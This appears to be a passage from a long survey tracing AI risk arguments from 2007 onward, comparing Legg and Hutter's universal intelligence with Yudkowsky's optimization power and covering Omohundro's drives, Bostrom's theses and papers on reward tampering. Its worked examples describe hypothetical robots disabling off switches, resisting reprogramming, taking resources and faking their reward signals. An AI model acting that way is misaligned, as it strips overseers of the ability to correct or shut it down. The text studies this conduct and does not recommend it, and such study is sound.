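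Toby's intuition fits a definition in the 2007 paper, where Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. A very short program can print ten million zeros, but a program for even a simple tune needs instructions for turning notes into MP3 data. Yudkowsky came close to the same idea in his post on economics, where he wrote that some spaces are easier to search than others and that he preferred to ask how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches them. If the search for an algorithm generates programs at random, its difficulty depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that works.

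But Legg and Hutter deliberately weight environments by complexity instead of difficulty. An environment that rewards repetition is very simple, while one that rewards nice songs has a minuscule weight because it needs a description of human taste. On these two tasks, the printer of zeros therefore scores higher than the composer in universal intelligence, as it does in optimization power. Legg and Hutter would call the printer of zeros unintelligent because it fails almost everywhere else, and Yudkowsky could say the same.

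Toby told Yudkowsky that he saw Yudkowsky's measure so far as "no more precise than Legg and Hutter's definition". He asked for an example that gave a figure for intelligence as well as for optimization power. Yudkowsky couldn't calculate a figure for intelligence because he had no rule for combining tasks. Legg and Hutter's formula includes such a rule, so it is more precise on this point.

### Goals and luck

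A tester who uses universal intelligence supplies the goal, while an observer who uses optimization power may have to infer it. With the deceptive lamp, an observer gives the hill-climber 39 bits if they think its goal was the brightest light, and 40 if they think its goal was to put every switch in the wrong position. Hanson's worry that an observer could claim a system preferred whatever it did comes up again in the discussion of *Introduction to optimization*, a later LessWrong post. Yudkowsky's message-length test guards against this, but only if the observer watches the system more than once. Supplying the goal avoids the problem, but a capable agent with a different goal may then get a low score.

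This difference is about who sets the goal, and it doesn't require different mathematics. In another exchange on the blog, Legg suggested to a reader a utility function that assigns 1 to alternating between two states and 0 to everything else. He added that any textbook on reinforcement learning contains examples of utilities defined over histories. He evidently saw little difference between the rewards in his own formula and the utility functions Yudkowsky's readers were discussing.

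The measures also treat luck differently. If two people each make one random guess at the password and only one gets it right, her optimization power is 20 bits and the other's is zero. Universal intelligence gives both the same expected reward, a little under one in a million. Yudkowsky could reply that one lucky guess doesn't make an optimization process, but his formula doesn't include that condition. Universal intelligence, however, is an average, so measuring it requires running an agent repeatedly in different environments. Nobody can do that with an industrial economy, but an observer can at least try to estimate how unlikely its products are.

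### Rank and amount

Suppose an environment gives a single reward at the end. Agent C always gets 0.6. Agent D has an equal chance of getting 1 or 0, so it averages 0.5 and C does better. If we square every reward, C gets 0.36 and D still averages 0.5, so D does better. Squaring doesn't change the order of the outcomes, so each outcome is still worth the same number of bits.

Legg and Hutter don't have to decide which version is right, because both count towards an agent's total. The environment with squared rewards is usually only a few bits more complex than the original. Under Yudkowsky's measure, the two versions are identical.

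*How to measure optimisation power* begins by objecting to this. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and such an AI "is not one to fear". Commenters attributed the small gain to the problem itself. If half of all solutions already achieve at least 99 per cent of the possible value, another hundred bits of optimization can't add much.

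That reply is correct, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how much harm an AI could do. Two AIs might each score 40 bits, one by arranging pebbles on a beach and the other by designing a virus. An observer has to know how good or bad the outcomes are for people, which the number of bits doesn't show.

Yudkowsky's measure is hard to extend to include amounts of utility because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. One approach in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome. But if someone adds a catastrophe that has no chance of happening to the list of outcomes, nearly all the utility comes from avoiding it, and an optimizer gets almost no credit for anything else it achieves.

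### Computing cost and incomputability

Legg and Hutter leave the amount of computing used out of their measure of intelligence, while Yudkowsky divides optimization power by it. Much of this disagreement is about words. Their "intelligence" is roughly his "optimization power" across many domains, and their "efficiency of intelligence", meaning intelligence per unit of computing, is roughly his "intelligence".

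The two measures still treat time differently, because Legg and Hutter's environment pauses until the agent acts, unlike the real world. One participant in *How to measure optimisation power* argued that an AI with only a year to produce something gets no credit for an exhaustive search that would take longer. When the outcome happens in the real world, slowness already lowers the number of bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Legg and Hutter's argument that a definition needn't mention physical limits therefore works better for his measure than for their own.

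Dividing by time as well would create another problem. In a comment on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), a repost of one of Yudkowsky's October essays, Richard Kennaway suggested counting bits per second. But he noted that the score would then be proportional to clock speed, and speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold wouldn't make it intelligent. Counting operations instead of seconds would avoid this, but the hill-climber would still do very well on its lamp.

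Neither measure is computable in general, but optimization power is easy to calculate for a small, well-defined problem. For the lamp, counting the settings gives 40 bits, whereas universal intelligence depends on Kolmogorov complexity even there. Legg and Hutter outlined a way to approximate it by generating random programs, using them as environments, and averaging the agent's results.

### Natural selection, and what remains in dispute

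Yudkowsky's measure can score natural selection, although he called evolution stupid by human standards because it is wasteful. Legg and Hutter's measure applies to a program that breeds solutions, if the program treats reward as fitness. It doesn't apply to evolution on Earth, because nobody can set evolution a task such as chess and reward it for winning.

Legg and Hutter remark that if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Yudkowsky could accept that bacteria score highly on this measure without concluding that they are highly intelligent, by attributing the score to the process that produced them.

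If both sides had used Yudkowsky's vocabulary, they could have agreed that Goetz's algorithm exerts a great deal of optimization power on one kind of problem but has hardly any intelligence. Legg came close to saying this when he wrote on the blog, "Not all optimisation processes are worthy of the name 'mind'." The argument over whether intelligence should include efficiency is also mostly about words.

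Other disagreements would remain whatever words people used. Squaring the rewards reverses the ranking of C and D, so anyone comparing them has to decide whether the amounts matter. Another disagreement is whether evolution has a score at all. Legg and Hutter also fixed in advance how much each environment counts, so they must give an environment involving a lamp with 40 switches far more weight than one involving a taste for music. Yudkowsky didn't fix any weights, so he could call a great composer highly intelligent, but he had no formula to show that he was right.

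## 2008–2014: risk arguments that rest on utility or optimization

Arguing that advanced AI could be dangerous doesn't require an exact measure of intelligence. The best-known arguments from 2008 to 2014 rest only on the assumption that an AI is very good at achieving its goals, and in most of them this means maximizing expected utility.

### Yudkowsky's chapter

Yudkowsky's chapter, which Hibbard had criticized in draft, appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the subject to cite. He argued instead from biology and psychology.

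Yudkowsky first explains why people are so alike. If a complex adaptation requires ten genes and half the population carries each one, only 1 person in 1,024 has the whole adaptation. Evolution can therefore build complex machinery only from genes that nearly everyone shares, and people differ in the details. AI designs have no common ancestry, and Yudkowsky suggests that two of them might differ more than a person differs from a petunia. So knowing that something is intelligent tells us very little about its goals.

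Yudkowsky argues against the hope that a clever machine would correct a bad goal by itself. His example is the old magazine covers on which insect-like aliens carry off women. An illustrator might defend such a cover by claiming that advanced aliens would discover the appeal of soft skin and re-engineer themselves to like it, but an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change.

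He also thought that people underestimate intelligence because the word reminds them of professors with high IQs. He used it to mean the ability that separates humans from other species, which let an animal without claws or armour build tanks and reach the Moon.

Together these premises imply that someone could build a very powerful machine while being badly wrong about its goals. Yudkowsky compares such a builder to an alchemist, who has a recipe for gold but can't explain why it should work. Since at least 2003, Yudkowsky had also believed that most goals would lead a machine to harm people. The premises don't imply this, and Steve Omohundro gave the fuller argument for it.

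In his chapter, Yudkowsky writes of "optimization processes" and uses his own informal notion of general intelligence. He doesn't rely on a reward signal or specify what an AI would maximize.

### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He predicted that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

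Omohundro's argument starts with a system that has a goal and can change itself. Such a system benefits from understanding and improving itself, but it needs a clear goal to judge what counts as an improvement. *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript that his company Self-Aware Systems published, gives the example of a chess player that should also play checkers. The player has to decide how much a game of chess is worth compared with a game of checkers, and a utility function puts both on one scale. Omohundro then appeals to the expected utility theorem, which he traces to von Neumann in the 1940s and to Robert Aumann and others in the 1960s.

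The other drives follow from having a utility function. Omohundro argued that almost all such systems will protect the function from modification and prevent corruption of the equipment that measures utility. They will also try to avoid harm to themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

The weakest step is the inference that an agent with goals has a utility function. The theorem applies to agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, and it doesn't show that other agents will come to satisfy them. The usual argument that they will is that inconsistency wastes resources. Suppose a robot prefers working on the second floor to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. It could keep taking the lift to a floor it preferred until its battery ran out, so making its preferences consistent would save power.

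But some inconsistencies do little harm in practice. Bostrom later considered agents with inconsistent probabilities, to whom a bookmaker could sell a set of bets that is certain to lose. He pointed out that correcting the probabilities takes effort and gains an agent little if it doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker. Much the same is true of inconsistent preferences, so an AI might improve itself a great deal without becoming a perfect utility maximizer.

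Omohundro's rational agent comes from economics, and his argument would work without a reward signal, though his wording can obscure this. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, describes a chess robot with a utility function that "rewards" winning games. "Rewards" here means only that the function gives a higher score to more wins.

Omohundro's derivation doesn't depend on AIXI, although he had some contact with people who knew about it. He thanked Carl Shulman for comments on the talk, and in 2010 Shulman and Joshua Fox published a paper on AI risk that used AIXI as its model of intelligence.

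### Three robots and an off switch

A small example shows how expected utility leads agents with different goals to the same means. Suppose one office robot delivers coffee, another waters plants, and a third calculates digits of pi. Each values only the amount of its own work done over two days, and can do 10 units a day. Each robot has a 50 per cent chance of being switched off by a technician after the first day. It can prevent this by disabling its switch, which takes a fifth of the first day.

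If the robot leaves the switch alone, it expects to do 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 units. If it disables the switch, it does 8 + 10 = 18. All three robots disable the switch, although none of them values its own survival. In general,

$$EU(\text{disable})-EU(\text{leave})=sV-c$$

where *s* is the chance of being switched off, *V* is the utility of the work the robot would then miss, and *c* is the utility it gives up by spending time on the switch. The calculation is the same whether the units are cups, plants or digits.

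Now suppose the technician, instead of switching the coffee robot off, may reprogram it to water plants. The robot decides using its current utility function, which assigns no value to watering plants. By that measure, being reprogrammed is as bad as being switched off, so the robot has the same reason to prevent it.

A similar argument applies to acquiring resources. If nobody threatens the switch, each robot expects to do 20 units in two days. Suppose it can spend half a day fitting a motor that doubles its speed. It then does 10 units in the rest of the first day and 20 on the second, for a total of 30. The total is still 30 if the motor comes from the office lift, because none of the three utility functions gives any weight to people who need the lift.

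The robot's choice depends on the values of *s*, *V* and *c*. If the chance of being switched off is only 10 per cent, *sV* is 1 and *c* is 2, so the robot leaves the switch alone. If its goal is to deliver one cup on the first day and nothing more, *V* is zero, so it also leaves the switch alone. Expected utility theory explains why many different goals can favour the same action, but it doesn't determine how often *sV* exceeds *c* in the real world.

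In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the existing arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and offered formal models to support them. Other researchers later proved theorems about when optimal agents seek power.

The robots in the example receive no reward. The calculation would be the same if *V* and *c* were sums of reward, so the argument applies to reward maximizers too.

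### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012), a philosopher at Oxford, divided the argument into two claims. He used the name "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

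The paper appeared in *Minds and Machines*, which had published Legg and Hutter's measure, but Bostrom used his own definition of intelligence, roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. This let him set aside the question of whether some goals are irrational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. His indifference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, Bostrom argues, even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could be an excellent planner and lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them.

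Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom adds that it may be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, especially one that respects human interests. But he thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values.

His list of convergent means resembles Omohundro's: survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive", noting that most people have good reason to file a tax return but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

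Bostrom also gave more attention to exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust its promises. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to become more intelligent, and some agents may come to need less intelligence, as when a young sea squirt attaches itself permanently to a rock and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that arrives late may find that others have already taken the resources.

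The case for unlimited expansion is strongest for a superintelligence with no rivals and mature technology. It could gain access to a large part of the universe by launching one self-copying space probe, so it would need very little effort to acquire extra resources. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use distant matter for computers and defences.

A modest goal wouldn't necessarily prevent this. In a footnote, Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that it had counted correctly. Suppose a robot whose goal is to deliver one cup is 99 per cent sure it has succeeded, and each check removes nine-tenths of its remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.009 to its expected utility, the second adds 0.0009, and the gains never reach zero. The robot will keep checking if doing so doesn't reduce its utility and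 it has no better option. But if each check reduces its utility by 0.001, it will stop after one. The footnote's conclusion therefore depends on Bostrom's stated condition that there be no relevant cost.

At the end of the paper, Bostrom describes an AI that cooperates with people for as long as this helps it calculate more digits of pi, but stops if it comes to expect more digits from destroying humanity. Yudkowsky gave Goertzel a similar warning about an AI that is helpful only while it is weak. The goal of Bostrom's AI is to calculate digits, and it needs no reward for doing so.

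### The definitions merge

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute published *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a survey of the case for concern about AI. They quoted Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition of intelligence and called it the "optimization power" concept. Like Yudkowsky, they then divided optimization power by the resources used, but they adopted neither Legg and Hutter's formula nor Yudkowsky's measurement in bits.

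They argued that machines have large advantages over brains, that a machine able to do AI research could use these advantages to improve itself, and that the improved machine would probably pursue the convergent means Omohundro and Bostrom had described. A superintelligent machine without carefully chosen goals could therefore be disastrous for people.

The merged definition caused a problem for the first of these steps. The draft listed more computing power and faster signals than nerve fibres can carry among the machine's advantages. In the LessWrong comments on *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon, Intelligence Explosion*, a reader pointed out that more computing power would increase only optimization power, not intelligence as the draft defined it. Muehlhauser and Salamon concede this in a note in the published text. The argument still holds, because a machine that outwits people by using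 a warehouse full of computers is just as dangerous as one that does so efficiently.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) are clearer about what they accept from Legg in a companion chapter, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They argue that people associate intelligence with good qualities such as honesty, so they propose calling a superintelligent machine a "machine superoptimizer". They then imagine a powerful genie that will enforce any moral theory exactly as stated. It might painlessly kill everyone if told to minimize human suffering, or, if told to satisfy people's desires, rewire their brains so that they wanted only to lie on the ground. The danger comes from combining great power with a goal that nobody has managed to state correctly.

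In their notes, Muehlhauser and Helm say that Legg's informal definition captures what they mean by optimization power but that his formula doesn't. The formula measures an agent's performance only on reinforcement learning problems, and they wanted to include goals about the state of the world. They also objected that Legg's agent stands outside its environment, so its computing uses no physical resources. When they wrote about an advanced AI's goals, they explicitly excluded the reinforcement learners of the time. They thought such an agent might tamper with its own reward and might never become superintelligent because it doesn't model itself.

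They do discuss a superoptimizer that tries to maximize reward signals, which might fill its surroundings with tiny minds that each give themselves the highest possible reward. But the tiny minds receive these rewards. The superoptimizer counts them, as the coffee robot counts cups, and needn't receive any itself.

The merger therefore mostly changed citations and vocabulary. If we replace "intelligence" with "ability to achieve goals" in these texts, their arguments for danger stay the same. Omohundro had made his argument without either definition, and Muehlhauser and Helm rejected the part of Legg's work that involves reward. The merger did give "optimization power" a second meaning, so that it could refer to an agent's general ability to achieve goals as well as to Yudkowsky's measure in bits. In *What is Intelligence?*, Muehlhauser (2013) kept the broader meaning in a working definition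 for MIRI, the institute's new name, but admitted that the definition was imprecise.

### Optimization power in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the term a third meaning. There it is the effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. He set it against "recalcitrance", which is how strongly the system resists improvement:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence}=\frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

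If skilled engineers work for a year on a system that is nearly impossible to improve, they apply a lot of optimization power in Bostrom's sense. By Yudkowsky's measure, they have achieved few bits of optimization, or none, because the system is hardly better than before.

Bostrom used the equation to think about how quickly an AI might overtake people. The philosopher David Thorstad calls the underlying idea the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems will learn to improve their own intelligence and then do so at an accelerating rate. Suppose an AI does most of the work of improving itself, and the effort it can apply is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. The equation doesn't determine which case is more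 likely. Yudkowsky raised much the same open question in 2013, about the returns on investing in intelligence.

The book's main argument combines rapid growth with the two theses of 2012. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, it could have almost any final goal, and most such goals would give it reasons to take resources and remove threats. Bostrom discusses reward signals as one way of giving an AI its goals, but the main argument does not depend on them. He still uses his own definitions of intelligence.

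### Whether the argument uses two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They deny that these two premises together show that AI threatens human survival, because they think each is true of only one kind of intelligence, and not the same kind.

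In his book, Bostrom introduces superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Müller and Cannon take this to mean general intelligence, like ours but greater. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, however, requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon classify Legg and Hutter's definition as instrumental, along with AIXI and expected utility theory.

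Müller and Cannon doubt that an instrumental intelligence could become dangerous enough. A chess program that plays better than any human isn't a threat, because it considers only moves on the board. Omohundro's chess machine becomes dangerous when it starts to reason about its power supply and the people who might turn it off. To do this, it has to consider more than the problem it was given, as a general does when she gives up a battle to win a war. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason this broadly wouldn't also consider whether winning at chess is worth it.

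They illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary future version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. According to the standard argument, it could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent, but it couldn't think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it shouldn't stab people because stabbing hurts them. They call this distinction arbitrary.

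A defender of the argument can distinguish what a machine knows from what its utility function values. A machine that predicts people well will know that stabbing hurts them, and that people who think stabbing is wrong will try to stop it. This knowledge affects which plans will succeed, so an instrumental intelligence has reason to acquire it. But its utility function does not count the pain as a bad result. The machine could consider adopting a different goal, but it would judge the change by its present goal and would usually reject it, for the same reason that the coffee robot resists reprogramming.

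Müller and Cannon's examples fit this answer. The general withdraws because she wants to win the war. In another example, an adult lets a child win at chess because he wants both of them to enjoy the game. Each sets aside one goal for something else they already value. The ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments includes setting goals aside in this way, so both premises can use the same notion of intelligence.

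Müller and Cannon consider a related reply, that a machine might see which goals it ought to have and still not be motivated to pursue them. They answer that this claim needs its own defence, and that anyone who makes this assumption no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. The second point is doubtful, because Bostrom had already said that one way the thesis could be true is if an agent's existing desires are strong enough.

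The reply works for a machine that has a fixed utility function, but it doesn't show that a machine with broad, human-like reasoning would have one. People revise their goals partly because they have many that conflict, and an AI might do so for the same reason. Whether trained systems maximize utility at all is an empirical question.

How much this matters depends on how strong a conclusion one wants. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, the LessWrong post that introduced the paper, the conclusion is only that a superintelligence "might" have a goal at odds with human existence. That requires only that such a machine could be built. Showing that catastrophe is likely would also require evidence that the machines people actually build will tend to have dangerous goals and keep them. Müller and Cannon themselves think that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause very great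 damage if people designed or used it badly.

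## 2008–2026: risk arguments that rest on a reward signal

One series of papers starts from AIXI, which values only reward, and is about what such an agent would do if it could control its reward signal. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments that AI could be dangerous don't depend on a reward signal. Legg wrote about the dangers of AI before any of these papers appeared, but he didn't base his argument on reward either.

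### Danger in Legg's thesis

After several chapters of mathematics, Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), discusses whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He finished it in June 2008, before he and Yudkowsky argued about measuring optimization in bits.

Legg thinks the human brain can't be the most intelligent machine possible. The brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts, and the wires on a chip carry signals about 4 million times as fast as nerve fibres. He considers several ways to build something better, including scaling AIXI down, simulating a brain, and evolving programs on a computer. He can't estimate how likely each is to work, but he says it isn't obvious that they will all fail. If one succeeded, somebody would soon build a larger machine, which could design even better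 machines. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Legg argues that even a small chance of it is a reason to prepare early, because ethical debate has usually lagged behind technology.

Legg sees the danger as one of power, which he writes "amplifies intention". A superintelligent machine would by definition be able to achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments, so it would come close to absolute power. This argument uses Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as a premise about danger. Legg doesn't say what the machine would want or discuss reward tampering. He mentions universal intelligence only as a tool for building AI. Someone evolving programs could use it to choose which ones to breed from, starting with trivial problems and adding harder ones. He doesn't discuss what a program bred to collect reward might do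 later.

Legg calls the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organization working on safe AI. He names Yudkowsky as its main researcher and notes that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. He also mentions Bostrom's warnings. The institute listed one of Hutter's works among its core readings, and Nick Hay, a PhD student associated with it, was studying whether AIXI could help researchers analyse the safety of intelligent machines. After his PhD, Legg won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to *machine super intelligence*, an Upcoming listing for one of his talks.

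The two groups were therefore in regular contact by 2008. Legg's case for concern resembles the institute's more than Hutter's earlier remark about agents manipulating their teachers. But Legg could have found the argument in Good's article, which was available to everyone, so the resemblance doesn't prove that he took it from Yudkowsky.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau published *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a formal argument about agents that can control what they observe. Ring worked at the Swiss institute where Legg had done his doctorate, and Legg thanks Orseau in his thesis. The paper places a "delusion box" between an AIXI-like agent and the rest of its environment, and every observation passes through it. At first the box changes nothing, but each action the agent takes includes a small program for the box to run, so the agent can replace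 its observations with any others it likes.

They ask which of four agents would use it:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
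| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Leaves it alone most of the time |

For the reinforcement-learning agent they calculate how confident it has to be that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to this, and let *r̄*, which is less than 1, be the average reward it expects to earn without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most *r̄* if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

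$$P>P\bar r+(1-P)\qquad\text{or}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

A coffee robot that averages a reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it averages 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91 per cent sure. Most agents would start using the box sooner, because these thresholds assume that in a world without a box, honest work earns full reward and trying to use the box earns nothing.

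The goal-seeking agent receives no reward, but it would use the box even more readily. Its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. Suppose the robot needs ten steps to make coffee but could use the box to show itself a convincing film of the job in three. Trying for the film has the higher expected utility if the probability that the box exists is above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. The photograph of full cups over the camera lens was a crude version of the same trick. Ring and Orseau's argument therefore applies to any agent whose utility depends only on what it observes, whether or not it receives a reward.

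They compare the reinforcement-learning agent with a drug user, but point out that the agent can change its reward without changing its other observations, so it can still reason and learn about the world. This difference is another reason to doubt Hutter's comparison with hard drugs.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard agrees that the arguments aren't complete proofs, although they look formal. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored enough to learn about the box. They show what a well-informed agent would do, but not how long an actual robot would take to become that well informed.

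Hibbard proposes making utility depend on the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. The robot would first build a model of the office and then count the cups in it. A good model would include the photograph over the lens, so the photograph would not add to the count. But the designers have to specify what counts as a cup before they know what the robot's model will look like. Hibbard had defended reinforcement against Yudkowsky five years earlier. His new design was closer to what Dai had asked Hutter for in 2002, an agent whose objectives refer to the world itself.

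### Agents that can die

An agent facing no threats could use a delusion box to give itself perfect reward. Ring and Orseau therefore also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They compare the other agents with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

In one special case, they argue, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the survival agent. In this case, the environment can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to give no reward. The agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step while its original program is running, but the reward is 0 if the simpleton takes over. The agent therefore maximizes its reward by planning only for its program's survival.

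This conclusion resembles Omohundro's claim that an AI will try to avoid harm to itself, but Ring and Orseau derive it from the AIXI equation and their "delusion box". They cite six works, all by Hutter, Orseau, Ring, Jürgen Schmidhuber or Solomonoff, and none by the rationalists. Dixon-Luinenburg's 2020 revision of a LessWrong page notes that Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. The page links to a message that appears to date from January 2005. Ring and Orseau may have heard that argument, but Hutter had made a similar remark in print, and they worked in his framework.

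The paper says little about human beings. It does suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use its box, and that the agent could make a place safe by hiding, "by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment". The paper doesn't say what the threats are, but an agent that could eliminate them might well count the people able to switch it off among them.

They recommend building knowledge-seeking agents, because such an agent would learn little from a box that shows it only what it has written itself. Orseau developed the idea separately in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), which describes an agent that needs no teacher and tries only to explore its world as well as possible. This avoids self-deception, but it may not be safe. An agent that is interested in everything might take an office apart to learn from it, and its utility function gives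 no weight to the effect on the people who work there.

### Learning a utility function

Daniel Dewey, who was associated with the Singularity Institute, published *Learning What to Value* at the same 2011 conference. He used the universal-AI school's equations to argue against building the agents they describe. If a designer rewards an agent for winning at chess, for example, the agent plays only to get the reward, and it has no reason to play once it finds an easier way to get it. Hibbard summarizes the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* as saying that such agents will alter their environments to get reward whether or not this achieves what their designers wanted.

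One alternative is to give the agent a fixed utility function over histories, but then the designers have to write down everything they care about. Dewey proposed a "value learner", which is uncertain about its utility function and learns about it from experience. In simplified notation, it scores an action *a* by

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

where *h* is a possible history, *U* is a possible utility function, and *P(U | h)* is the probability that *U* is the right one, given that history.

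Suppose the office robot thinks it is 80 per cent likely that its colleague wants coffee and 20 per cent likely that she wants the plants watered. Doing the right job is worth 1 and doing the wrong one is worth 0. Fetching coffee immediately scores 0.8. If asking her first would settle the question but reduce the job's value by a twentieth, asking scores 0.95, so the robot asks. Putting a book on the reward button scores 0, because neither utility function assigns any value to the button being held down.

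Some readers doubted that this was a new kind of agent. When Welch and Tyler (2011) discussed a draft in an online newsgroup, Curt Welch complained that Dewey had written a paper about reinforcement-learning machines without mentioning reinforcement learning. The published version does mention it. If the robot computes a score and acts to raise it, one might call that score an internal reward.

Whether the label fits depends on what the robot predicts. A robot that predicts the number in its memory, and acts to make that number as large as possible, has a reason to overwrite its memory. A value learner applies its utility functions to the histories it predicts, and a history in which it overwrites its memory contains no coffee. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same point by calling the value learner's updates abstract instead of physical. Welch's objection would still apply to a machine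 that was meant to be a value learner but was built to maximize the number in its memory.

The hard part of the design is *P(U | h)*, which determines what counts as evidence. Suppose the coffee machine often breaks, so coffee succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, while watering always succeeds. If the robot asks its colleague an open question, its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68, ignoring the cost of asking. If it can talk her into saying "plants", and *P(U | h)* treats her answer as decisive however the robot obtained it, its expected utility is 1. A better rule would give no weight to an answer the robot had talked her into. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong studied this problem in agents that learn their values and designed an "indifferent" agent to avoid it.

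Value learners resemble Yudkowsky's 2001 design, which treats what its programmers say as evidence about what they mean. Dewey expressed this kind of design in terms of AIXI, and the universal-AI school later worked on it too. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hutter and Tom Everitt proposed an agent that receives a reward signal but treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function. They borrowed Ring and Orseau's idea that the agent may see a distorted signal. For example, if the agent has set its sensor to always report 1, a reading of 1 isn't evidence of anything. They also restricted the agent's actions to remove its incentive to tamper.

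### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a hypothetical box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. After training, everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box or that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

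The agent's designers can't teach it that using the paper is cheating. To punish it, they have to lower its reward, which still comes from whatever the camera sees. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied its designers, and "no observation can refute that".

Their argument requires six assumptions, which say roughly the following:

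1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of experimenting, and acts rationally on them.
3. It probably has no large built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended, as against the goal of controlling the physical signal.
4. An experiment to tell the two goals apart costs little, whichever is right.
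5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker player at any game that it is possible to win.

The assumption about bias looks the weakest, because designers try to give their systems exactly that bias. To test it, suppose the box displays 0.6 and the agent has 1,000 steps left. Trying the paper costs it 0.1 once if the box is what matters. If the camera is what matters, the paper gains it 0.4 at every step, or 400 in total. With *p* as the probability of the camera hypothesis, the experiment is worth trying if

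$$400\,p>0.1\,(1-p)$$

which is true for any *p* above 1 in 4,001. The designers' bias would have to be about 4,000 to 1, or 12 bits under the simplicity prior. With a million steps left it would have to be about 4 million to 1, or 22 bits. A moderate bias therefore doesn't help much. AIXI is unlikely to have even a moderate one, because a program that describes human satisfaction is probably much longer than one that reads a number from a camera.

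But these calculations apply only to an agent that has considered the camera hypothesis and cares about its future reward. Training might produce an agent that never considers the camera, or one that learned to value good states of the world rather than the number. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealized planner that must learn its goal, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems resemble it.

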